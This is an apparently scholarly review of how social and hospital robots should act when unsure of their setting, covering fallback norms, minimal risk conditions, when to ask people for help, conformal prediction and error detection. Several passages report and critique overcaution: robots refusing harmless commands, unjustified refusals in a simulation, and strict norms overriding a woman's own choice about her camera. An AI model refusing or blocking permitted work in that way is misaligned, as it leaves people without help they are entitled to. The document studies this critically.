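Holding back can cause harm when the robot has a duty to act. Suppose a robot on its night round sees a patient sitting on the edge of his bed. He may be restless, or he may be about to fall. If the robot follows the strict noise norms for a room full of sleeping patients, it says nothing. If the man then falls, the robot has failed in its duty by staying silent. The delivery robot in Chandler may have made a similar mistake when it stopped and waited at a police operation.

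Even if silence counts as an act, a rule that allows only what every plausible setting permits can leave the robot with no options. One plausible setting forbids a loud alarm and the other forbids staying silent, so the rule excludes both. A third option that neither setting forbids, such as a silent message to the nurse's phone, would help. Adding a few quiet ways to get help may be more useful to a hospital than a better rule for choosing between bad options.

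### Stopping as a safe state

The stop-and-wait rule comes from safety engineering, where designers look for a state that a machine can enter when something goes wrong. For driverless cars, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, calls this state the minimal risk condition. It is "a stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the driving system brings the car to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". Depending on the circumstances, the car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane or return to its depot. The British standards body BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) includes the risk of "a collision or other loss" in its definition. That wording fits social robots better, since most of their mistakes involve no collision.

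*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a "minimal risk condition", despite its name, need not have the lowest possible risk. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be doing the best it can and still be in a dangerous place. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes separating the condition a car can attain from the condition people should expect of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best that any driving system could do. If the car hits a deer and loses its sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best that this system can do, but the system has still failed, because the car is mechanically able to reach the shoulder. By the same reasoning, a hospital robot that stops in a doorway because it can't identify the room has not done enough, since it can still move and people need to get through the door.

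Choosing where to stop also requires the robot to read the situation correctly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

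According to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because it detected a slipping wheel, but it never recognised that a person was underneath. The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure. The car was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, but it had misread the type of accident.

Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software so they would stay still in similar cases. Staying still would have been right for this pedestrian, but it can't be the right response to every collision or doubt. Koopman notes that Cruise already had a record of interfering with emergency responders and blocking roads.

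The crash also bears on the remaining assumption behind strict norms, that the actual setting is on the robot's list of possibilities. An act that every listed setting permits is safe only if the list is complete. Pepper's table permits filming in both kitchens and libraries, so a robot that has narrowed a room down to those two might film in what is actually a changing room. Designers can reserve some probability for "something else", but the robot has no norms for that entry. If it had to follow the norms of every imaginable setting, it could hardly do anything.

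### How people react to a robot that refuses

Restraint may make people see the robot less favorably, though experiments on refusal are encouraging at first sight. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, gave 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and based in Ukraine, ten short scenarios in which someone makes a risky request of a robot. In one, a supervisor asks it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and voiced concern about people getting hurt, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

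But every request in the study was dangerous, so the robot was right to refuse each time. We can't use the ratings to predict how people would treat a robot that refuses to photograph a kitchen because it thinks it might be in a bathroom.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to choose between complying, refusing in several ways, asking for clarification and proposing an alternative. A simple program that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8% of risky commands. A trained robot caused harm on only 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode, compared with 10.6 for the simple program, and 78% of its refusals were justified, compared with 91%. The trained robot therefore made roughly four unjustified refusals per episode, and the simple program made about one.

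Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation can't really test their premise that refusing too often erodes trust. Its formula raises trust after safe outcomes and explanations and lowers it after harm, but has no penalty for refusing a harmless command. Under unfamiliar conditions, the robot that refused most often (31.2 times per episode) had the highest average trust, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also found that the simulated robots' score for refusing at the right times fell from 0.81 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect, when the robots could no longer ask or propose an alternative. The robots had come to depend on having a choice besides obeying or refusing, much as the robot on the night round needs its silent message.

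The wording of a refusal also matters. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied commands that were both wrong and difficult for a robot to carry out, such as throwing a cup of hot coffee at someone. They conclude from people's preferences that a robot should consistently mention the norm when it refuses, even if it also couldn't carry out the command. They cite earlier work in which a robot became less likeable when the politeness of its refusal didn't match the seriousness of the violation. This problem is likely to be severe for a robot that refuses by mistake, since it rebukes someone for a proper request. Hanson and colleagues didn't test that case, because all their commands violated a norm at least slightly.

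Some people may also dislike the ability to refuse itself. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) describes a survey of 176 people in the United States who watched videos of robots. Those who saw robots that could disregard commands considered them more of a threat than those who saw robots that could only obey. A robot that refused needlessly would probably do little to reassure them.

### Whose caution is it?

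Someone has to decide which norms count as cautious, and groups disagree about what most needs protecting. A rule against discussing medicines in front of relatives protects a patient who wants privacy, but if a patient relies on his daughter to translate and help him decide, the rule withholds information he wants her to have. If the engineers and the staff they consult all come from similar families, they may mistake their own habits for good manners in general, and the robot will then apply those habits whenever it is unsure of the setting.

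Cautious norms can also be paternalistic, meaning that they override someone's choice for that person's own good. Suppose a woman who lives alone is afraid of falling and asks her robot to keep its camera on while she is in the bathroom. A robot with strict fallback norms would refuse. Someone she has never met would have decided that her privacy matters more than her safety, when that should be her decision in her own home. This objection is much weaker if a visitor might be in the bathroom, because the robot would then be protecting someone who hasn't agreed to the camera.

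Letting users vote on the fallback norms doesn't remove either problem. The daughter who translates may belong to a small minority on the ward, and people sometimes endorse a norm only because they believe everyone else does.

### Fallbacks for one place and a short time

Designers can meet some of these objections by choosing fallbacks for each site. A robot can usually identify the building it is in, even when it can't tell what is happening in the room. A hospital could decide with its staff and patients that an unsure robot on a ward should message a nurse and move to the wall. A library might have the robot stop talking and stay where it is. People within one hospital will still disagree, and two of its wards may need different fallbacks. But the people affected can find out who chose the norms and ask for a change.

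A time limit can keep a robot's brief caution from becoming a long obstruction. Waiting helps only if something may change, such as voices becoming audible or a nurse coming out of the room. If nothing has changed after half a minute, waiting another half-minute will probably add little, and the robot needs a next step. But the limit can be too short. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval before moving again.

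The robot can also withdraw to a place that people have marked as safe in advance, such as a charging bay or an alcove. It then has to recognise only that place. But setting off can be dangerous, as the pedestrian under the car and the patient leaning on the robot both show. Before withdrawing, the robot should therefore check whether anyone is touching it or lying in its path.

Hospitals would also need to record where their robots end up. According to an SAE note of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a draft UN regulation for automated driving did not require a report when a car reached its fallback condition but stopped in an unsafe place. A hospital that logged every completed withdrawal as a success would similarly miss a robot that parked across a fire exit, or one that reached its charging bay without telling anyone about a man on the floor.

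## When should a robot ask a person, and when should it act on its best guess?

A robot that can't tell whether it is in a kitchen or a bathroom has a third choice besides filming and leaving its camera off. It can ask someone. A question takes up a person's time and attention, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely to prevent a bigger loss. The robot can estimate this beforehand:

value of asking = expected cost of the best act now − expected cost after the answer − cost of asking

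In the earlier example, the chance of a bathroom is 10%, the penalty for filming in one is 100, and the penalty for missing a kitchen picture is 5. Without asking, the robot does best to leave its camera off, for an expected penalty of 4.5. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1, which is also an invented number. If the answer is always right, the robot makes no mistakes afterwards, so the value of asking is 4.5 − 0 − 1 = 3.5.

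Now suppose the person is right 90% of the time, whichever room it is, and the robot does what the answer suggests:

| Actual room | Answer | Chance | What the robot does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 81% | Films | 0 |
| Kitchen | Bathroom | 9% | Leaves the camera off | 9% × 5 = 0.45 |
| Bathroom | Bathroom | 9% | Leaves the camera off | 0 |
| Bathroom | Kitchen | 1% | Films | 1% × 100 = 1 |

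The expected loss is 1.45, or 2.45 when the question itself is counted, so asking still reduces the expected loss by 2.05. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 1% of cases in which someone wrongly tells the robot that it is in a kitchen.

If answers are always right, the robot should ask when the chance that it is in a bathroom is between 1% and 80%. Below 1%, filming without asking has a smaller expected loss than asking, and above 80%, so does leaving the camera off. If answers are right 90% of the time, the range shrinks to between about 1.7% and 24%. The upper limit falls so far because wrong answers lead to more bathroom recordings as the chance of a bathroom rises. At a 10% chance of a bathroom, the robot should ask only people who are right at least about 76% of the time.

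A question is also useless if no answer to it would change what the robot does. Pepper picked its questions at random. In four of the five kinds of place, it asked whether it was allowed to listen, and the answer was always yes. This did no harm because Pepper was collecting norms for later use, but a robot running an errand should ask only about things that affect the errand.

Before there were social robots, C. K. Chow worked out, in papers of 1957 and 1970, when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to classify one. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of t, the machine should decline whenever its most probable label has a probability below 1 − t. For a robot, if both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 5 and asking a question carries a penalty of 1, t is 1/5, and the robot should ask whenever its best guess is less than 80% likely to be right.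 Chow's rule gives every error the same penalty, but the formula for the value of asking also covers mistakes with unequal penalties and answers that may be wrong.

### Do models take the price of a question into account?

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested whether vision-language models make this trade-off. In their simulation, a robot arm has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and has to work out why. It can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person, played by a script, names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs work out as:

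acting = 11 − 10p

asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have the same expected penalty when the robot's best guess is right 58.8% of the time. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, since the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. One that is right 80% of the time should act, since the expected penalty is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. If the penalty for the question itself is only 1, the threshold rises to 82%. If it is 10, the robot should never ask.

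None of the six models followed this pattern, even when the prompt stated the penalties. Three of them asked every time, whether the penalty for a question was 1 or 10. Another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. A fifth asked in 11% to 89% of cases depending on the prompt's wording, but the size of the penalty made no difference. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. When working out from camera frames why objects were dropped, one model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 every time. Another always reported 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

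Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should use a model's measured accuracy and explicit costs to decide when it should ask. The six models they tested are fairly small, and larger ones may do better. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini asked for clarification more often when it was uncertain. But across the models tested there, answers from people rarely improved performance, and many of the questions were uninformative.

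### Conformal prediction, step by step

Much of the recent work on robots that ask for help builds on KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable scores into a shortlist with a known chance of containing the right answer. For a robot that plans with a language model, it works like this:

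1. The model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then picks a letter. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as scores.
3. Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect 400 calibration cases and label the right option in each. For every case they calculate 1 minus the score of the right option, which is high when the model did badly.
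4. They sort these 400 numbers and take one near the top as the cutoff, q. For a target of 85% it is the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up.
5. In a new case, the robot shortlists every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
6. If the shortlist has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.8, so that the robot shortlists options scoring at least 0.2. At a doorway, the delivery robot's model gives 0.50 to knocking and waiting, 0.28 to driving straight in and less than 0.2 to everything else. Two options make the shortlist, so the robot asks. (These scores are invented.)

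The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case is drawn from the same pool as the 400 others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401. The chance that it falls within the cutoff is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in that case the right option is on the shortlist. This holds however bad the model is. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained, KnowNo still reached its target, but it had to ask in 86% of cases. (In practice KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cutoff, so that one set of 400 cases is enough to rely on with 99% probability.)

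Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food, with a target success rate of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Office kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | Never |

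Asking helped a great deal, but the robots needed someone nearby for most of their tasks. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, short of its 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, but a robot can still fail while carrying it out, for example by dropping the bowl.

The guarantee also depends on the person giving the right help. If a robot with an 85% target asks in 67% of cases and gets a wrong answer in a tenth of them, its guaranteed success rate falls to about 78%. The description of the scene must also be accurate, and in a setting error it isn't. If the description calls a patient's room an office, driving straight in may be the only option on the shortlist, in which case the robot won't ask. A hospital could reduce this problem by calibrating on descriptions produced by the robot's own cameras and having someone who knows what each room was label the right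 options.

### An 85% guarantee can still miss every bathroom

KnowNo controls how often the robot is wrong, but doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. Suppose a robot estimates a 90% chance that it is in a kitchen and a 10% chance that it is in a bathroom, and so scores "film" at 0.9 and "leave the camera off" at 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.2, only "film" makes the shortlist, so the robot films without asking. The expected loss is 10, compared with 4.5 for leaving the camera off and 2.45 for asking someone who is right 90% of the time.

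The guarantee is also an average over all cases, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If 50 rooms in 1,000 are bathrooms, a robot can get every bathroom wrong and still meet a 95% target. It can also do much worse than average when it acts alone. KnowNo's kitchen robot acted without help in 33% of trials and had the wrong plan in 13% of all trials. If every wrong plan occurred when it acted alone, it was wrong in about 39% of those trials. Some may instead have occurred when it asked for help but the right option wasn't on its shortlist.

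A hospital could calibrate the robot separately on bathrooms, but a guarantee as high as 99.9% would require at least 999 labelled bathrooms, because with fewer the required rank is beyond the end of the list. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 simple cases in about an hour and a half, so the labelling is feasible. Finding 999 bathrooms that are typical of the ones the robot will enter is harder.

### When the new setting is unlike the old ones

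The argument about ranks fails if the new case comes from a different pool. A robot calibrated on 400 offices and meeting rooms has no guarantee on a hospital ward. Its shortlists may still contain the right option 85% of the time, or only 40%, and the robot could not tell which from the calculation. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, writes that the guarantees "collapse" once conditions change. He proposes measuring something that tracks the change, such as traffic density, generating artificial data for the new conditions, and calibrating on that data with an allowance for its inaccuracy. For a hospital robot, the equivalent measure might be the number of people in a corridor, but the robot could not tell a ward from an office by any single number.

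According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), changing how a language model is run can break its calibration even when the tasks stay the same. Engineers may therefore need to recalibrate a robot after a software update, even if it stays in the same place.

A planner can still perform well when conditions differ from those it was calibrated on. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, calibrated a planner on small grid worlds with keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 tasks in another grid world with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Its success rate was 98.1%, against a target of 95%. But the four types of task were the same in both worlds, whereas moving a robot from an office to a hospital ward changes which acts are right as well as which objects are in the room.

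### Successors that ask less often

*CoFineLLM* mainly aims to reduce the number of questions a robot asks. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for leaving a wrong option on the shortlist beside the right one. At a target of 95%, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The share of missions it completed without any help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%.

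A robot may also need help because it can't do the task, and a clearer instruction won't fix that. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, add "none of the above" to the list of options the robot can carry out. If several options make the shortlist, the robot asks a question. If "none of the above" is the only one, the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movements, and later trains on the corrections. The researchers calibrated the system on 80 cases with a target of 85%. When a robot arm had to put a cup in a bin or a block in a hole, clarification raised its success with ambiguous instructions by 15%, and training on the corrections raised it by another 15%.

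Yuan and colleagues also changed how the model scores its options. It first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then scores each option separately under each meaning:

score of option y = sum of p(y | meaning) × p(meaning) over all possible meanings

A social robot could use the same formula with settings in place of meanings, so that it would still consider a 25% chance of being in a patient's room when it plans. When the researchers had the model reason step by step before giving its scores, it often overestimated the ambiguity, and in some tests the robot asked almost every time.

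Two other projects use vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and instructions directly into movements. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses the threshold for asking by running whole tasks and counting how many fail, because one doubtful movement can spoil the rest of the task. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty at each small step to predict when a robot needs help. It treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline, but concludes that these models need methods designed for long sequences of movements.

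All of these systems ask about tasks, such as which bowl to pick up or which way to turn. None of the tests measured whether a robot asks at the right moment about the kind of room it is in.

### Questions that make a bad act seem acceptable

A robot's badly chosen question can also change what people think is right. In his doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) reports two experiments he ran with Tom Williams on what happens when a robot asks for details of an improper command.

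In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online imagined a robot with some basic ethical training in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. They rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Then 31 of them imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right. The other 29 imagined the same exchange, but with an instruction to inspect the computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

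People in the first group came to think that the robot saw less wrong with destroying a computer, and they saw less wrong with it themselves. Jackson reports Bayes factors of about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for people's own view, which means the data fit a real difference between the groups that many times better than no difference. The results were similar in the second experiment, where people watched videos of a real robot. For both questions, the difference between the groups was probably between about 0.5 and 1.6 standard deviations, which is moderate to very large.

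Jackson explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people expect each other to ask only for information they need. Someone who would never destroy a computer doesn't need to know which one you meant. By asking, the robot implies that it is willing to destroy at least one of them. If it then refuses to destroy the one on the left, it still hasn't taken back what it implied about the other.

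Only one group in the first experiment read an order to destroy anything, so part of the effect may have come from the order and not from the robot's question. Some people may have assumed that whoever gave the order had a good reason, for instance that the computers were due to be scrapped. Jackson also limits the claim to people's judgements in the situation they had just read about. The experiment doesn't show that they would care less about other people's computers a week later.

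The remedy is for the robot to check what it is willing to do before it asks. In Jackson and Williams (2020), *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, the robot simulates every possible meaning of the command in a copy of its model of the world, and drops any that are forbidden or that it can't carry out. If several meanings are left, it asks only about those. If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts. If none are left, it explains why it can't do any of them. Jackson and Williams report that this reduced both problems in a test with human participants.

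Suppose a hospital robot is carrying a box of gloves for the ward and a box of incontinence pads for a patient, and a visitor asks it to read out "the label". With this method, the robot would offer to read only the label on the gloves. But the check relies on the norms of the setting the robot believes it is in. If it mistakes the hospital for an office, both labels pass, and it asks the visitor which one to read. To guard against this, the robot could run the check under every setting it still considers plausible and offer only the options that all of them permit.

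### "Is a patient using this room?" or "May I come in?"

A robot can ask a person to clarify the setting or an action. The robot Pepper did both. Confirming the name of a place took about five seconds, and asking up to three yes-or-no questions about what Pepper might do there took about ten.

Asking about the setting is usually more efficient than asking about each act. If the delivery robot learns that a patient is using the room, it knows how to apply all five rules that differ between an office and a patient's room, from knocking to reading out the label. At Pepper's pace, five questions about acts would take about 17 seconds. A question about the setting is also easier for a bystander to answer, because the bystander has to state a fact rather than give permission.

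Asking a person what setting it is in helps a robot only if it knows the norms of that setting. A robot that knows nothing about dialysis units learns little from being told that it is in one, and would do better to ask whether it may come in. Asking about a specific action also accounts for local exceptions, such as a ward where nobody knocks because the noise wakes the patients.

Asking for permission also differs from asking about the setting because the answer can give the robot permission it didn't already have. A patient who tells the robot it may come in may be doing just that. But he can permit only what is his to allow. He can let the robot hear about his own medicines, but he can't let it film the man in the next bed. Permission for one act also doesn't cover others, so a robot that may enter still shouldn't read out the label.

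Jackson and Williams's findings also suggest that when an act would be seriously wrong in one of the possible settings, it is better for the robot to ask about the setting than to ask permission. A robot that may be in a bathroom could ask "Is this a bathroom?" Asking "May I film in here?" would imply that filming in bathrooms is open to discussion. This is only an inference, because their experiments did not test either question.

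### Whom to ask

The best person to ask knows the answer, has the authority to give it and isn't busy, but these may be three different people. A visitor in the corridor has time but may not know whether the patient is dressed, while the nurse who knows may be measuring out a drug. In Los Angeles, bystanders who seemed to wave a delivery robot through police tape had no authority to do so. KnowNo and Pepper avoid the problem by assuming that whoever answers is right.

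The penalty for asking a question also depends on who has to answer it. At a 10% chance of a bathroom, even a perfect answer saves only 4.5 units. If the penalty is 1 for interrupting a receptionist and 10 for interrupting a nurse holding a syringe, the robot should ask the receptionist if it can and otherwise ask nobody. Researchers working on these systems have mostly assumed such penalties instead of measuring them. Pathak and Krishna chose a penalty of 3 per question, and Ayub and Wagner arbitrarily limited Pepper to three questions because they expected more to annoy people. Frequent questions would also add to the interruptions that hospital staff already face. A robot that made 60 deliveries a day and asked as often as KnowNo did in the office kitchen would ask about 40 questions a day.

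A robot can interrupt people less often by checking other sources first. A hospital robot, for example, could look up whether a bed is occupied. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a system that translates instructions into formal logic, consults a second language model when the first is unsure, keeps only the options that both have shortlisted, and asks a person only if more than one is left. This works less well if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Pathak and Krishna also let the robot read its own force sensors for a penalty of 0.5. Once the penalty for asking a person was 6 or more, reading the sensors became the best choice for four of the six models. The other two couldn't make good use of the readings.

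The wording of the question also matters. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, warn that people may give wrong or uncertain replies to questions that are hard to answer. When their robot has to work out which of several similar objects a person means, it asks about a visible feature, such as colour or shape, that is easy to name and narrows the choice quickly. Similarly, most people could tell a robot whether there is a bed in the room, but they might hesitate if it asked whether the room was a "clinical area".

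Asking a person helps only if the robot understands the answer. In Pathak and Krishna's main test, the scripted person named the cause of a failure in nearly the same words as the model's list of options. When the researchers reworded the replies to sound like everyday speech, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%, while two others held steady. One reply said that the object "skidded out", and the robot concluded that there had been no object. Similarly, if a nurse answers a robot's question about the setting with "he's just having his wash", the robot still has to work out that it should stay outside.

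### When nobody answers in time

A question may get no answer, especially at night. If the chance of an answer in time is r, and the robot falls back on its best act otherwise, then with perfect answers:

value of asking = r × (expected cost of the best act now) − cost of asking − cost of waiting

In the filming example, the best immediate action now has a loss of 4.5, and asking has a loss of 1. Leaving out any loss from waiting, asking is better only if the chance of an answer is above 22%. Waiting does almost no harm when the risk is a missed kitchen picture. If a patient may have fallen, waiting could be dangerous, so the robot should call a nurse at once instead of first asking someone in the corridor whether they also heard a thud. Fallback norms can guide what the robot does while it waits.

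Asking early avoids much of the problem. A delivery robot has its list of rooms in the morning, so it could send the list to the ward desk and ask which rooms have patients in them. Staff can reply when they have a free moment, which makes the question less disruptive and an answer more likely. But the answers go out of date as patients move, so the robot still needs to check for signs of a change at the door.

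### When the question itself breaks a norm

Pepper asked its questions aloud, so in the first library it had already spoken by the time it learned that even quiet speech was not allowed. A robot that whispers "Is anyone asleep in here?" may likewise wake the person it is trying not to disturb.

The cost of asking therefore depends on the setting, and the robot doesn't know the setting yet. It can handle this by treating the question as one more act whose cost varies:

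expected cost of asking = sum of p(i) × (cost of asking in setting i) over all settings i

Suppose there is a 75% chance that a room is an empty office and a 25% chance that a patient is asleep in it. If speaking has a penalty of 1 in the office and 20 beside the sleeping patient, the expected penalty for asking aloud is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75. If texting the nurse has a penalty of 1 in either case, texting is much better, even if she takes a minute to reply.

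Even a silent question can reveal private information. If the robot shows "Is Mr Hughes being washed?" on its screen in the corridor, every visitor who walks past learns something about him. The robot can avoid this by asking "May I come in?" or by sending a message that only the nurse can read.

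## How can a robot find out that it misread the setting, and what follows if it does not?

After the delivery robot mistakes a patient's room for an office and drives in, its sensors keep collecting evidence. A bed rail, a blood-pressure cuff and a nurse's low voice all suggest that the room is not an office. The more certain the robot was when it entered, the less likely this evidence is to change its belief.

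Suppose it was 99% sure of an office and gave the remaining 1% to a patient's room. It then sees a bed rail, which is 20 times likelier in a patient's room than in an office. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, multiplies the odds by that factor:

odds of office to patient's room = 99 : (1 × 20) = 99 : 20

After seeing the bed rail, the robot is still 83% sure it is in an office. If it then notices the cuff, and this cue is as strong as the first and independent of it, the odds become 400 to 99 in favor of a patient's room, a probability of 80%. A robot that acts on the most probable setting therefore needs two strong cues before it lowers its voice, and it may have read out the label by then. A robot that also weighs how bad each mistake would be can react sooner. If reading out the label in a patient's room is 20 times as bad as keeping quiet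 in an office, the robot should stop once the chance of a patient's room passes 4.8%, and the bed rail alone has raised it to 17%.

The second cue has to be independent because seeing the same bed rail in the next camera frame adds almost no evidence. The robot may also have become so sure in the first place by counting one cue repeatedly. Suppose it started undecided between an office and a patient's room, then saw a desk, which is three times as likely to appear in an office. That should make it 75% sure it is in an office. If it counts the same desk again in each of the next four frames, the odds rise to 243 to 1, or 99.6%. If it had counted the desk only once, the bed rail would have raised the probability of a patient's room to 87%.

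No amount of evidence helps a robot that gives the patient's room a probability of zero, since zero times 20 is still zero.

### Switching norms at every doorway

A robot can also revise its reading of the setting too easily. Suppose it judges the setting from scratch at every doorway while giving a visitor directions. It will whisper after glimpsing a bed through an open door and speak up again after glimpsing a filing cabinet, so the visitor will hear only half the answer.

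How easily the robot switches depends on how often it expects the setting to change. With two possible settings, and a chance s that the setting has changed since the last look, it first adjusts its old belief:

adjusted p(office) = (1 − s) × p(office) + s × p(patient's room)

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new cue. Starting again from 99% for the office, with cues 20 times likelier in a patient's room, the results are:

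| Assumed chance of a change (s) | Patient's room after one cue | After two cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 80% |
| 1% | 29% | 89% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |

At 50% the robot has no memory, so each look alone determines which setting it thinks it is in. That is ideal if it really has entered a patient's room, but a visitor's wheelchair in an office would make it switch just as quickly. If one look in 50 is misleading and the robot takes 200 looks on its round, it will switch wrongly about four times and have to switch back. At 0% it ignores a single misleading cue, but it is slow to notice a real change.

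A designer can set s high at doorways and low inside rooms. It shouldn't be zero inside, because a budget meeting can turn into a leaving party without anyone moving the robot. The designer can also use different thresholds for switching in each direction, which engineers call hysteresis. For example, the robot could adopt the norms of a patient's room once the probability that it is in one passes 20%, and go back to office norms only when that probability falls below 5%. This stops the flickering and guards against the worse mistake of using office norms in a patient's room, but the robot will sometimes whisper needlessly in offices.

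### Reading the mistake from people's faces

People often notice the mistake before the robot detects it. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, examined 201 videos of human–robot encounters that had gone wrong. The people in them moved their heads a lot, gestured very little and often smiled. According to *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (2023), a report on a workshop where Giuliani presented this research, they sometimes also stopped moving when the trouble began.

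Detecting errors reliably from such signals has proved difficult. The ERR@HRI challenges invite research teams to build detectors and compare them on the same recordings. For the 2025 challenge, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, supplied data on faces, head movements and speech from about 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Teams had to detect two kinds of error. One was a departure from the behaviour the designers intended, such as interrupting the user. The other was a mismatch with what the user expected, which coders inferred when the user interrupted to correct the robot.

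| Organisers' own detector | Errors caught | False alarms in 20 test sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the design | 39.54% | 163 |
| Mismatches with the user's expectations | 29.03% | 97 |

The first row amounts to about eight false alarms per session, and sessions averaged nine minutes. Judging by the published scores, about one alarm in six was genuine for the first kind of error and one in twelve for the second. The second detector was 97% accurate on short stretches of recording, but only about 3% of the stretches contained an error of that kind, so a program that never raised an alarm would have scored about as well. Two teams later beat both detectors.

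The 2026 edition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used raw webcam video of people watching clips. In one task, a program had to tell from a viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure, by either a robot or a person. The organisers' program labelled nearly everything a failure, so its balanced accuracy was 50.4%, where guessing gives 50%. In the other task, the clips stopped before the outcome, and the program had to tell whether the viewer expected it to go badly. The organisers' program did slightly better than chance on this task. Three teams beat the organisers' program on at least one task. All the viewers were watching videos at home, so nobody was reacting to a robot in the same room.

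### People who notice and show nothing

Weak programs only partly explain why robots fail to notice their mistakes. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people talk to a robot about recipes. The robot interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or said too much or too little. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

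Janssens and colleagues' best detector had an AUC of 0.48. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random exchange with a mistake than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same method reached 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused. The researchers also showed 20 of the recipe exchanges, without sound, to 17 human raters. The raters were right 56% of the time and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button people used to report mistakes may have contributed, since people who have just reported a mistake have less reason to frown at it.

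People react more visibly when the robot is handling things they want. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university corridor for three weeks. It made 43 errors, such as failing to put a capsule in the machine, and people reacted to all but one. But they also smiled and talked when nothing was wrong:

| Reaction | During errors | During the rest of the visit |
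|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% of errors | 62% of visits |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

A grimace or a helping hand is therefore much better evidence of an error than a smile, but most errors produced no grimace. The first reaction came an average of 19 seconds after the error, by which time the delivery robot would have finished reading the label, although the delay varied widely.

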